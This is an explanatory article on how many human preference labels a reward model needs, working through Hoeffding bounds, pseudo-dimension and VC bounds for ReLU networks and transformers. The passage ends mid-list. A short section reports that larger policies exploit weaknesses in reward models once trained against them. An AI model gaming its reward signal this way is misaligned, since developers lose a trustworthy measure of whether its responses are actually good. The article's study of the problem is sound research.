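# Pseudo-dimension bounds for ReLU networks and the number of human preference labels a reward model needs

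## Reward models, preference labels and the errors to be bounded

A reward model is a neural network that gives a score to each response a language model might write. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two responses is better, then use its scores to train the language model, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. The reward model ranks some pairs the wrong way round. Developers can measure how often this happens on the judgements they have collected, but they want to know how often it will happen on new ones. Theorems from statistical learning theory give the number of examples needed to ensure that the measured error is close to the true error.

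Bounds based on a network's parameter count don't give a usable estimate of how many preference labels a reward model needs. They become informative only when there are about as many labels as parameters. Current reward models have billions of parameters, while public collections of human preferences over text hold tens or hundreds of thousands of labels. Measuring the error of a finished reward model takes far fewer labels. About 4,600 fresh judgements are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size. Neither calculation covers what happens after a language model has trained against the reward model and begun to write responses unlike the ones people judged.

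### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its responses high scores. In the last step, the language model is called the policy.

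A comparison, or preference label, is one human judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. It does not rate how good either response is. Both may be wrong, as Lambert notes, and the chosen one is then only less bad than the other.

A single preference label often combines the judgments of several people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* how the chipmaker NVIDIA built one of the main public collections of these labels. The team took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Three to five annotators then rated each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise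 averaged them. Pairs with a tied average stayed in the published data, but the team did not train reward models on them.

The network usually starts life as a language model. Developers attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. To connect scores with human choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

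P(a person prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator chose y_c and rejected y_r, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to bring down the average of this quantity over all n training comparisons.

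Suppose a reward model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. If the annotator chooses the first response, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. The gradient on each score is equal in size to the probability the model gave the rejected response, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Labels the model gave a low probability therefore change the network more.

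Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have produced the same prediction. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that predicted preferences don't change when the same amount is added to every score for a prompt, even if that amount differs between prompts. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons within prompts give no reason to think that a response scoring 1.2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 0.9 on another. Zhao recommends judging reward models by how often they order held-out pairs correctly, their calibration and their downstream effects, not by their raw scores.

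The Bradley-Terry formula also makes assumptions about people. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, it assumes that every response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator perceives this utility with some personal bias and picks whichever response looks better, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. They also note that reward modelling uses the formula in an unusual way. In the classical setting, each competitor plays many matches. For instance, the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had ranked 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared only once, so n comparisons cover 2n responses, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each. The network has to infer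 scores from features that responses share. Because a reward model has to score text it has not seen, its error on new pairs matters much more than its fit to the pairs it was trained on.

### Reward models and preference data in 2026

When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use the result of that check as the reward. Learned reward models score what a program cannot check, such as style, helpfulness and open-ended writing. Developers now use both. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers send each training sample to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on its task. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of hand-written rules and two kinds of learned reward model.

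Several recent systems use a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of the responses before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. Theorems about networks with a single numerical output don't transfer directly to these systems, but the calculations for held-out testing still apply because they use only a record of which pairs the model judged correctly.

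Some teams collect no labels and use an existing reward model instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its language model against an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Such a team has no control over how many labels the reward model was trained on, but it can still decide how many to collect for a test.

Wang and colleagues' collection holds 40,476 comparisons, against 9,125 in its predecessor, and involved more than 6,400 annotators. Lambert counts this HelpSteer series as the largest recent human preference data released for models. Larger training sets tend to combine several sources. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, which included both HelpSteer collections and pairs the developers generated. *RightDiff* (2026) uses about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, one of which pairs working programs with deliberately broken copies, so its labels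 do not record human preferences. Specialised collections are smaller. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, introduces 6,858 human comparisons of websites built by AI agents. Images are the exception, and *PosterReward* (2026) reports that one image dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million annotated comparisons.

Different reward models are often trained on the same public datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses HelpSteer3, along with votes from Arena users and synthetic safety data. Anyone testing a ready-made reward model on a public dataset should first check whether the model was trained on it.

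Outsiders don't know what preference data the leading companies hold. Lambert writes that these companies treat human preference data as a competitive moat, and that the balance between human and AI-generated labels in the latest models is unknown. Lambert puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a label from a strong AI model at less than a cent. Wang and colleagues' collection has at least three ratings for every pair, so reproducing it at a dollar per rating would cost at least $120,000.

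### What counts as an error

The simplest measure of a reward model's quality is its zero-one error, the share of comparisons it orders wrongly. Training error is this share among the n comparisons used to fit the network, and held-out error is the share among m comparisons kept out of training. Population error is the average share over the distribution that the data come from. Nobody observes population error directly, and the other two are useful insofar as they estimate it.

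Training minimises the logistic loss, which can change even when the zero-one error does not. Suppose a reward model separates the scores by 0.8 in each of four pairs and orders three of them correctly. Its zero-one error is 25% and its average logistic loss is 0.57. Multiplying all its scores by ten leaves the order of every pair and the error unchanged, but raises the average loss to 2.0, because the one misordered pair now contributes a loss of 8.0. The logistic loss thus penalises misplaced confidence, which the zero-one error does not measure. The order of the scores is enough for choosing the better of several responses, as Sun and colleagues stress, but reinforcement learning that feeds raw scores to the policy also depends on the gaps between them.

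Any misordered pair has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so the average logistic loss divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the zero-one error. The bound is loose. In the example above, before the rescaling, it is 82%, while the actual error is 25%. The zero-one error is also much easier to handle in theorems, because it is either 0 or 1 for a single pair, while the logistic loss has no upper limit.

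Even a perfect reward model has a population error above zero. If people prefer one response to another 69% of the time, a network with exactly the right scores will still disagree with 31% of the labels on that pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, treats an accuracy of 68–75% on validation pairs, or an error of 25–32%, as good. On that scale, an uncertainty of two or three percentage points is a substantial part of the difference between a mediocre reward model and a good one.

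The meaning of "population" also depends on which data the developers discarded. The MultiPref dataset has four human judgements on each of its 10,461 pairs. After the longest texts are removed, about 26% of the judgements are ties, and the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) drop these ties from both training and testing. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs on which their annotators disagreed most. An error rate measured on such data describes pairs on which people had a reasonably clear preference, but a deployed policy will also produce many pairs on which they don't.

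### What a guarantee promises

Nearly all the theorems assume that the comparisons are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same distribution and the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Preference data violate this assumption in several ways, for instance when the same annotator labels many pairs.

A typical guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error lies within ε of the population error. The probability is over the random sampling of the data. If δ = 0.05 and a hundred teams each collected their own sample by the same procedure, on average at most five would get a measured error more than ε away from the population error. No team could tell from its own data whether it was one of them.

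Such a guarantee is easy to prove for a reward model fixed before the sample is drawn, but hard for one chosen because it did well on the sample. If 1,000 scoring rules order pairs by coin flips, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them orders all ten comparisons in a training set correctly. That rule has a training error of zero and a population error of 50%. The ten comparisons would have been a fair, if small, test of any rule picked in advance, but they are misleading about a rule picked from a thousand because it fit them. Training a neural network searches through vastly more candidates, so a theorem that covers it has to show that training error and population error are close for every candidate at once, which learning theorists call uniform convergence.

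### Three questions behind one label count

"How many labels does a reward model need?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ by many orders of magnitude.

Determining how large n must be before the training error is informative requires uniform convergence, so the answer depends on the richness of the class of networks. The standard measure of richness for yes/no classifiers is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The pseudo-dimension extends it to networks that output scores. Zhao observes that the VC bound for neural networks is nontrivial only when the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on their 40,476 comparisons, or about 1.7 million parameters per comparison. Even for an 8-billion-parameter model, one label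 per parameter would cost $8 billion at a dollar per label.

The 70-billion-parameter model may still be good. Wang and colleagues' best conventional reward model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models. Zhao notes that many networks with far more parameters than examples predict well on natural data, even though they could have fitted arbitrary labels. A bound that requires billions of labels does not certify the training error, so the number of labels needed to train a good reward model has to be determined empirically.

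Working out how many held-out comparisons are needed to measure the error of an already trained reward model is an easier problem, because the network is fixed before testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result about averages of independent quantities, the chance that the held-out error differs from the true error by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²), where m is the number of held-out comparisons. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, layers or input features. Setting ε to 0.02 and the bound to 0.05 gives the figure of about 4,600 comparisons. The result holds only if nobody has used the held-out comparisons to choose or tune the model.

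Both numbers may no longer hold once a policy has trained against the reward model, because optimisation changes which responses the policy writes, and both kinds of guarantee concern the distribution that the comparisons came from. Zhao defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on the original responses and on those of the optimised policy. The problem seems to grow with scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller than the policy. More held-out labels from the original distribution would not reveal this, since they would only measure the error on the original responses more precisely.

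## Pseudo-dimension and the sample-size guarantee it gives

A richer class of models is more likely to contain one that fits the training data well by luck. The pseudo-dimension measures this richness as the size of the largest sample on which the class can reproduce any set of labels. When the training set is many times larger than the pseudo-dimension, a low training error is evidence of a low population error. For a tolerance of five percentage points, the standard theorem requires about 8,000 examples per unit of pseudo-dimension.

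Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began the theory for yes/no classifiers in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. The statistician David Pollard extended it to real-valued functions in a 1984 book, and in 1992 the computer scientist David Haussler adapted Pollard's version to learning problems with real-valued losses.

### Shattering

A set of k inputs has 2^k possible yes/no labellings. A class of classifiers shatters the set if it contains a classifier for every labelling, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives the example of intervals on a line, which label the points inside them "yes". An interval can contain both points of any pair, either one alone, or neither, so intervals shatter any two points. They can't shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two points without the middle one, so their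 VC dimension is 2.

Intervals on the real line have VC dimension 2 and two adjustable endpoints, but the VC dimension doesn't equal the number of parameters in general. Mohri gives the family sin(ωx) as a counterexample. It has one parameter, the frequency ω, but its VC dimension is infinite because any number of points can be placed so that each possible labelling is matched by some choice of ω.

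A reward model outputs a score instead of a yes or no. Pollard extended shattering to real-valued functions by attaching a threshold to each input and recording only whether the function's value is above it. A class of functions shatters k inputs if, for some choice of thresholds, it produces all 2^k patterns of "above" and "not above". The thresholds may differ between inputs but must stay the same for all patterns. The pseudo-dimension P is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters.

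Linear functions on the plane, f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c, are simple enough to check by hand. At the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), f takes the values c, w₁ + c and w₂ + c, which can be any three numbers. With all three thresholds set to zero, choosing c = 1, w₁ = −2 and w₂ = 0 gives the values 1, −1 and 1, which produce the pattern "above, not above, above". The other seven patterns can be produced in the same way, so P is at least 3.

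Now add the point (1, 1). Every linear function satisfies

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1).

If one function is above its thresholds at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not at the other two points, the thresholds at (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have a smaller sum than the other two. A function with the opposite pattern would require them to have a larger sum. Both can't be true, so at least one of the 16 patterns is missing whatever the thresholds are. Any four points in the plane satisfy an equation of this kind, so P is exactly 3. Mohri states in *Regression* that the pseudo-dimension of linear functions of N features plus a constant is N + 1.

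Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. If r is linear in two features of a response, plus a constant c, the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′) depends only on the differences between the features of y and y′. The constant cancels, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Sutherland (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, proves that linear classifiers without a constant have a VC dimension equal to the number of features. The class that orders pairs therefore has dimension 2, not 3. The theorem should use this dimension because it is the one for errors on comparisons.

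### From one model to a whole class

If a single reward model is fixed before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its measured error on n labels differs from its true error by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²).

The proof uses the fact that a non-negative quantity with average A reaches t with probability at most A/t. Sutherland applies this to the exponential of λ times the total deviation, where λ is any positive number. Each comparison contributes a factor of at most e^(λ²/8) to the average of that exponential, so the chance of an average deviation of at least ε in one direction is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Including deviations in the other direction gives the factor of 2.

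With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the inequality requires 738 comparisons. Cutting δ to one in a million raises this only to about 2,900. The bound on the failure probability shrinks exponentially as comparisons are added, which makes it practical to cover many models at once.

The tool for doing so is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For N reward models fixed in advance, the chance that any of them has a measured error off by ε or more is at most 2Ne^(−2nε²). It is therefore enough to have

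n = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

comparisons. For 1,000 models, again with ε and δ at 0.05, this is about 2,120, and for a million models about 3,500. Ten comparisons were too few to expose 1,000 scoring rules that order pairs by coin flips. With 2,120 comparisons, there is a 95% chance that none of those rules has a training error below 45%.

Neural networks have real-valued parameters, so N is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. A network stored on a computer has only finitely many possible settings, but the number is enormous. Sutherland's example is a 100-megabyte network, which has 800 million bits and so 2^800,000,000 possible settings. He calculates that getting within 20 percentage points of the best setting, with only 50% confidence, would take about 28 billion examples. The estimate is so large because the union bound counts each setting's chance of having a misleading training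 error separately. Two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter order nearly all pairs the same way, so if training error is misleading for one, it is almost certainly misleading for the other.

It is better to count networks by their behaviour than by their parameters. A reward model gets each of n comparisons right or wrong, so there are at most 2^n possible patterns, and infinitely many networks may share one. The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of distinct patterns that the class of networks can produce on any n comparisons.

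The union bound doesn't apply directly to these patterns, since they depend on which comparisons are in the sample. The standard proof avoids this problem by replacing the population error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the comparisons at any given position in the two samples makes no difference on average. The proof can therefore hold all 2n comparisons fixed and decide each swap by a coin toss. Only the coin tosses are then random, and each sample has at most Π(n) patterns. The largest gap between training and population error over the whole class therefore averages at most √(2 ln Π(n) / n).

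If the class can produce all 2^n patterns, this expression is about 1.2 for every n, which is vacuous because no gap between two error rates exceeds 1. The bound becomes useful only when Π(n) grows more slowly than 2^n. Sauer's lemma, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved, shows that this happens whenever the dimension is finite. For n ≥ P,

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, P) ≤ (en/P)^P,

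where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Up to n = P the number of patterns may double with every new input. Beyond that, it grows only like a power of n. A class of dimension 3 produces at most 166,751 patterns on 100 inputs, out of about 10^30 conceivable ones.

The lemma follows from Sutherland's proof by induction that the number of patterns a class produces on a sample is at most the number of subsets of the sample that the class shatters, counting the empty subset. The proof picks an input on which members of the class differ and splits the class by their output on it. The number of patterns in the whole class is the sum of the numbers in the two halves, and by induction each half has at most as many patterns as shattered subsets. If both halves shatter the same subset, the whole class also shatters the larger subset formed by adding the chosen input, which neither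 half shatters alone. The whole class therefore shatters at least as many subsets as the two halves' counts combined. No shattered subset has more than P inputs, so the number of patterns is at most the number of subsets of size P or less.

So far the bound covers only the average of the largest gap. Replacing a single comparison changes that gap by at most 1/n, so the gap is rarely far from its average. For the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, we add √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

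### The theorem and what it requires

Putting these steps together gives the following guarantee. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, let P be the pseudo-dimension of the class of losses, and let the n ≥ P training comparisons be i.i.d. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

population error ≤ training error + √(2P ln(en/P) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For the zero-one error, P is the VC dimension of the class that orders pairs. Mohri states the theorem with the same constants for any loss between 0 and M, with both square roots multiplied by M. Thresholds again extend the result from yes/no errors to real-valued losses. The average of a non-negative loss equals the area under the curve of the probability that the loss exceeds t, plotted against t. If the sample gives nearly the right share of losses above t for every model and every t, it also gives nearly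 the right average. The pseudo-dimension applies here because it is by definition the VC dimension of the yes/no classifiers that test whether the loss exceeds t.

The main term depends on n and P only through their ratio, so the requirement can be stated as a number of examples per unit of dimension. The equation has no simple formula for its solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. The table also includes the requirement from an older bound by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which Mohri gives for comparison. The main term of that bound is √(8P ln(2en/P) / n).

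| Size of the main term | Examples per unit of dimension | Same, older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 8,600 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.02 | 60,000 | 285,000 |

The choice of which version of the guarantee to use alone changes the required sample size by a factor of about five, so anyone comparing published sample sizes should check which version they come from. Halving the tolerated gap more than quadruples the required sample size, because of the logarithm.

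Below about 5.4 examples per unit of dimension, the main term exceeds 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Even at 37 examples per unit, a reward model that orders every training pair correctly is guaranteed only a population error of at most about 50%, the error rate of coin flips. The rows for 0.05 and 0.02 are the relevant ones for reward models, since good and mediocre models differ by only a few percentage points.

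For the linear reward model with two features, P = 2, so the main term falls to 0.05 at about 16,000 comparisons. With δ = 0.05, the sum of both terms falls to 0.05 at about 23,500. The confidence term doesn't depend on P and is 0.004 with 100,000 comparisons, so it matters here only because P is so small. The 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference bring the main term down to 0.05 only for classes of dimension 5 or less, such as linear scoring rules with five features.

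The theorem requires i.i.d. samples, but it holds for any distribution and any way of choosing among the models in training. Nagler (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, notes that the i.i.d. assumption can be relaxed, for example for time series or drifting distributions, but that this makes the analysis more complicated.

### How much of the requirement is unavoidable

The requirement of 8,000 examples per unit of dimension is partly due to a crude proof, but a better proof could not remove all of it. Suppose a population consists of P equally common comparisons that the class can order in every possible way, and people split evenly on each one. Every reward model then has a population error of 50%. If the training set has k labels for each comparison, one response will usually have a majority by chance, and a model that always picks the majority response has an average training error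 of about 50% − 40%/√k. With 64 labels per comparison, this is 45%, still five points below the population error. So no theorem that covers this population can guarantee a gap under five points with fewer than about 64 examples per unit of dimension.

That example concerns the reliability of training error, but finding a good model also takes a minimum amount of data. *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity* (Zhang, 2019) shows that any learning algorithm needs on the order of (P + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples to guarantee an error within ε of the best in the class, where P is the VC dimension. Choosing the model with the lowest training error needs at most on the order of (P ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², so a better algorithm could reduce the number of examples by at most a logarithmic factor and constants.

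The constants are still far apart. Mohri gives a lower bound of P/(320ε²), which is little more than one example per unit of dimension at ε = 0.05. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016) found the sharp constant in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*. When n is large relative to P, every algorithm has an average excess error of at least about 0.17√(P/n) on some distribution, so an average excess of 0.05 takes about 12 examples per unit. They also found a mistake in a textbook that gives the lower bound as 8P/ε², or 3,200 examples per unit at the same tolerance, when its proof supports only P/(512ε²).

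Kontorovich and Pinelis also restate an upper bound on excess error that has no logarithm, so the logarithm in the standard theorem comes from the method of proof. But that bound contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can calculate a label count from it. They think calculating the best upper constant exactly is beyond current methods. Better proofs might reduce the 8,000 considerably, but the dependence on P/ε² would remain.

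The lower bounds hold for *some* distribution, which may not be the one a developer has. The proofs use distributions chosen so that the label on one comparison gives no information about the right answer on any other. Human preferences are more regular. Someone who prefers a correct answer to a wrong one in chemistry probably does so in history too, and a network that has learned this regularity can order pairs it has never seen. A developer with fewer than P/ε² labels therefore has no guarantee from this theorem, but may still have a good reward model. Nagler adds that enlarging a deep network often improves its predictions, even though it makes bounds of this type worse.

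Even a perfect reward model disagrees with some of the preference labels, so the number of examples needed grows roughly like P/ε². If some model in the class had a population error of exactly zero, the number would grow roughly like P/ε, which at ε = 0.05 could reduce the requirement by a factor of about 20. Mohri gives a matching lower bound on the error in that case, proportional to P/n.

### Unbounded losses and the scale of the scores

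The theorem doesn't cover the logistic loss used in training, because that loss has no upper limit. Suppose one kind of comparison makes up one in 10,000 of the population, and a reward model misorders it by a score difference of 100,000 while ordering everything else correctly by a wide margin. The model's average logistic loss over the population is about 10. A training set of 1,000 comparisons has about a 90% chance of including none of that kind, and the training loss is then close to zero. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the population loss to about 100, but the training loss stays close to zero. If scores can be arbitrarily large, no finite number of labels is enough to guarantee that the training loss is close to the population loss.

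Limiting the scores solves the problem but increases the number of examples needed. If the network's output always lies between −5 and 5, two scores differ by at most 10 and the loss is at most slightly over 10, so the theorem applies with M of about 10. Bringing the main term down to 0.05, in units of logistic loss, then takes about 1.2 million examples per unit of dimension, 150 times as many as for the zero-one error. Mohri mentions that bounds for unbounded losses also exist, but a developer would have to justify the other assumptions they need, for instance about the moments of the loss.

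The logistic loss strictly decreases as the score difference in favour of the chosen response rises, so the loss is above a given threshold exactly when the score difference is below a corresponding one. The class of losses therefore has the same pseudo-dimension as the class of score differences.

Pseudo-dimension can also exaggerate how hard a real-valued loss is to estimate, because it counts a value as above its threshold even if the margin is a billionth. *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*, by Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, studies an alternative that Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced, now usually called the fat-shattering dimension. It requires the function's value to be at least γ above or below each threshold, so it depends on γ, the scale at which differences matter.

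Alon and colleagues illustrate the difference with the class of all functions on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and e^(−x). With small enough thresholds, this class shatters any finite set of integers, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. But the functions are all nearly zero at large x, so the fat-shattering dimension is only 2 at γ = 0.05 and 6 at γ = 0.001. Alon and colleagues prove that, for functions with values between 0 and 1, sample averages converge uniformly to population averages under every distribution exactly when the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. A finite pseudo-dimension is sufficient for this but not necessary. The lower bound of order P/ε² therefore holds for yes/no errors, where P is the VC dimension, but not for every real-valued loss.

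This matters most when a constraint, such as a limit on the size of the weights, keeps the functions from varying sharply. For linear functions with limited weights and inputs, Mohri gives bounds that don't include the number of features. The zero-one error doesn't benefit directly, since its values are always 0 or 1 and its fat-shattering dimension equals the VC dimension at every scale up to γ = 0.5. A common workaround is to count a training pair as correct only if the preferred response wins by some minimum score difference. The scale-sensitive theory then applies to the scores, but the training error in the guarantee goes up because it now includes pairs that the model orders correctly by less than that minimum.

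## Label counts from the bounds for ReLU networks and transformers

To get a label count from the theorem, a developer needs the network's pseudo-dimension. For ReLU networks, this is roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers times a logarithm, a result known to within a constant factor. At a tolerance of five percentage points, the theorem requires 5.7 billion comparisons for a network with 13,249 parameters and about 10¹⁷ for a transformer with 8 billion. Loose constants inflate these counts, but even with the best possible constants, the theorem would require far more labels than public collections of text preferences contain.

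### Counting the patterns a ReLU network can produce

The units in a ReLU network add up weighted inputs and a constant, then output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times WL log W. They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times WL log(W/L). The two expressions are close for realistic networks. With a million parameters and 20 layers, log₂ W is 19.9 and log₂(W/L) is 15.6. Both bounds also hold for the pseudo-dimension, because subtracting a threshold from the score is equivalent to adding one input connected directly to the output.

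The upper bound comes from fixing k inputs and counting the patterns of "above" and "not above" that the network can produce on them as its parameters vary. If there are fewer than 2^k patterns, the network does not shatter the inputs.

A network with one input a and two hidden units can have the output w₃·max(0, w₁a) + w₄·max(0, w₂a). For a = 1, the signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the parameter space into four regions. The output is 0 where both are negative, w₃w₁ where only w₁ is positive, w₄w₂ where only w₂ is positive, and w₃w₁ + w₄w₂ where both are positive. Each of these is a polynomial in the parameters. Larger networks have many more regions, but within each region the output on each of the k inputs is still a polynomial.

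Polynomials can't produce many patterns of signs. A polynomial of degree D in one variable has at most D roots, so k such polynomials change sign at most kD times in total along the line. The number of patterns therefore grows at most in proportion to k, instead of doubling with each new polynomial. A theorem that goes back to Hugh Warren (1968) extends this to w variables, where k polynomials of degree at most D produce at most 2(2ekD/w)^w patterns, provided k is at least w.

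Bartlett and colleagues apply Warren's bound one layer at a time. The sums in the first layer are linear in that layer's parameters, so the bound limits the number of regions in which every unit is on for the same inputs and off for the same inputs. Inside such a region, the sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree two in the parameters of both layers. Applying the bound again splits the region further, and so on up to the output, which has degree at most L. Multiplying the counts gives

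number of patterns ≤ 2^L · (2ekR/S)^S.

To get S, take for each layer the number of parameters in it and all earlier layers, then add these numbers up. R is the sum of each layer's number of units times its position. If the network shatters the k inputs, the number of patterns is 2^k, which doubles with every input, while the right-hand side grows only like a power of k. The two sides are compatible only if

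k ≤ L + S · log₂(4eR · log₂(2eR)).

The bound depends on depth through S. A parameter in the first layer affects the sums in all L layers, so it counts L times, while a parameter in the last layer counts once. If the units could only output 0 or 1, the later sums would not be polynomials in the earlier parameters, and the factor L would disappear.

For example, a network with 10 input features, four hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 704, 4,160, 4,160, 4,160 and 65 parameters in its successive layers, or 13,249 in total. S is therefore 704 + 4,864 + 9,024 + 13,184 + 13,249 = 41,025, and R is 64 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 5 = 645. The bound on the dimension is about 670,000, or 51 per parameter.

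### Storing labels in the weights

The networks in the lower bound store labels in the binary digits of their weights. For example, the binary fraction 0.101, which is 0.625 in decimal, stores the labels 1, 0 and 1 for three inputs. A network with 0.625 as a weight can reproduce these labels if it can read off any chosen digit, and a different weight gives different labels. Bartlett and colleagues use many such weights. One part of each input selects a weight and another part selects a digit, so a network with 100 of these weights, each with seven digits, can label 700 inputs in every possible way.

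Reading a binary digit takes a few layers. The network checks whether the number is at least one half, subtracts the half if so, and doubles the remainder to get to the next digit. With L layers it can read a number of digits proportional to L, which gives a dimension of order WL, as Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir showed in 1998. The newer construction reads r digits at once by testing in parallel which of 2^r intervals contains the number, which adds the logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can't read digits much faster than this, so this method can't give a much larger lower bound.

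Their theorem gives a network with 13,249 parameters and eight layers that can include 10,899 weights of seven digits each, so its dimension is at least 76,293, or nearly six per parameter. This network has over 10,000 inputs and is wired very differently from the one with 10 inputs, so the figure is not a lower bound for the 10-input network. But it rules out any smaller general upper bound for networks of this size that depends only on the number of parameters and layers.

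### From scores to comparisons

A reward model's errors depend on the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Bartlett and colleagues consider only a network that scores one input, but both of their proofs can be extended to this difference.

A larger network can compute the difference in reward between two responses by running one copy of the reward model on each and subtracting one output from the other. The two copies have twice as many units as one, but they share the same W parameters. The region-counting argument still works when units share parameters, because it depends only on the number of sums and the number of variables in them. The number of sums doubles and the number of variables stays the same, so R roughly doubles, but it appears only inside a logarithm. For the network with 13,249 parameters, the logarithm rises from 16.3 to 17.4, and the bound on the dimension rises by 7%, from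 about 670,000 to 716,000. Two copies with separate parameters would more than double the bound.

In the worst case, learning from comparisons is no easier than learning from single scores. The digit-reading network outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, whatever digits are stored in its weights. Pairing each of the 76,293 shattered inputs with the all-zero input therefore makes the difference in scores equal to the stored label, so the reward model can produce every possible combination of orderings within these pairs.

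### Transformers

Most reward models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information between positions in a text. The network computes a relevance score for every pair of positions and uses these scores to weight the information. Standard transformers use softmax attention, where the weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. In hard attention, a simplification that theorists favour, only the highest-scoring positions receive any weight.

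In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that a hard-attention transformer with a context of T tokens has a VC dimension of at most order LW log(TW), and that some such transformers reach order LW log(TW/L). Their upper bound uses the same region-counting argument. Which position has the highest score depends only on the signs of the differences between scores, and those differences are polynomials in the parameters once the earlier choices are fixed. For each position, there are about T²/2 pairs of other positions to compare, so the number of extra polynomials grows like T³, but the bound depends on T only logarithmically. For 8 billion parameters, doubling the context from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens raises the bound by about 2%.

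The lower bound comes from using the context as a lookup table. Its positions list all possible strings of about log₂ T labels, so a single attention step can fetch that many labels. Repeating this in every layer, for a number of groups proportional to W, gives the term LW log T.

Their transformers have ReLU units, fixed positional encodings and skip connections, but no layer normalisation, which rescales the values at each position to a standard size. Many current language models also have gated units, which multiply two sums. Yang and colleagues show that gated ReLU units multiply the upper bound by another factor of L. Each multiplication can double the degree of the polynomials, so the degree may grow exponentially with depth and its logarithm in proportion to L.

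Softmax is a bigger obstacle, because Warren's bound doesn't apply to exponentials. The known results for softmax transformers are much weaker:

- Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, derive a bound on the pseudo-dimension that grows with the square of the number of parameters. It leaves out layer normalisation.
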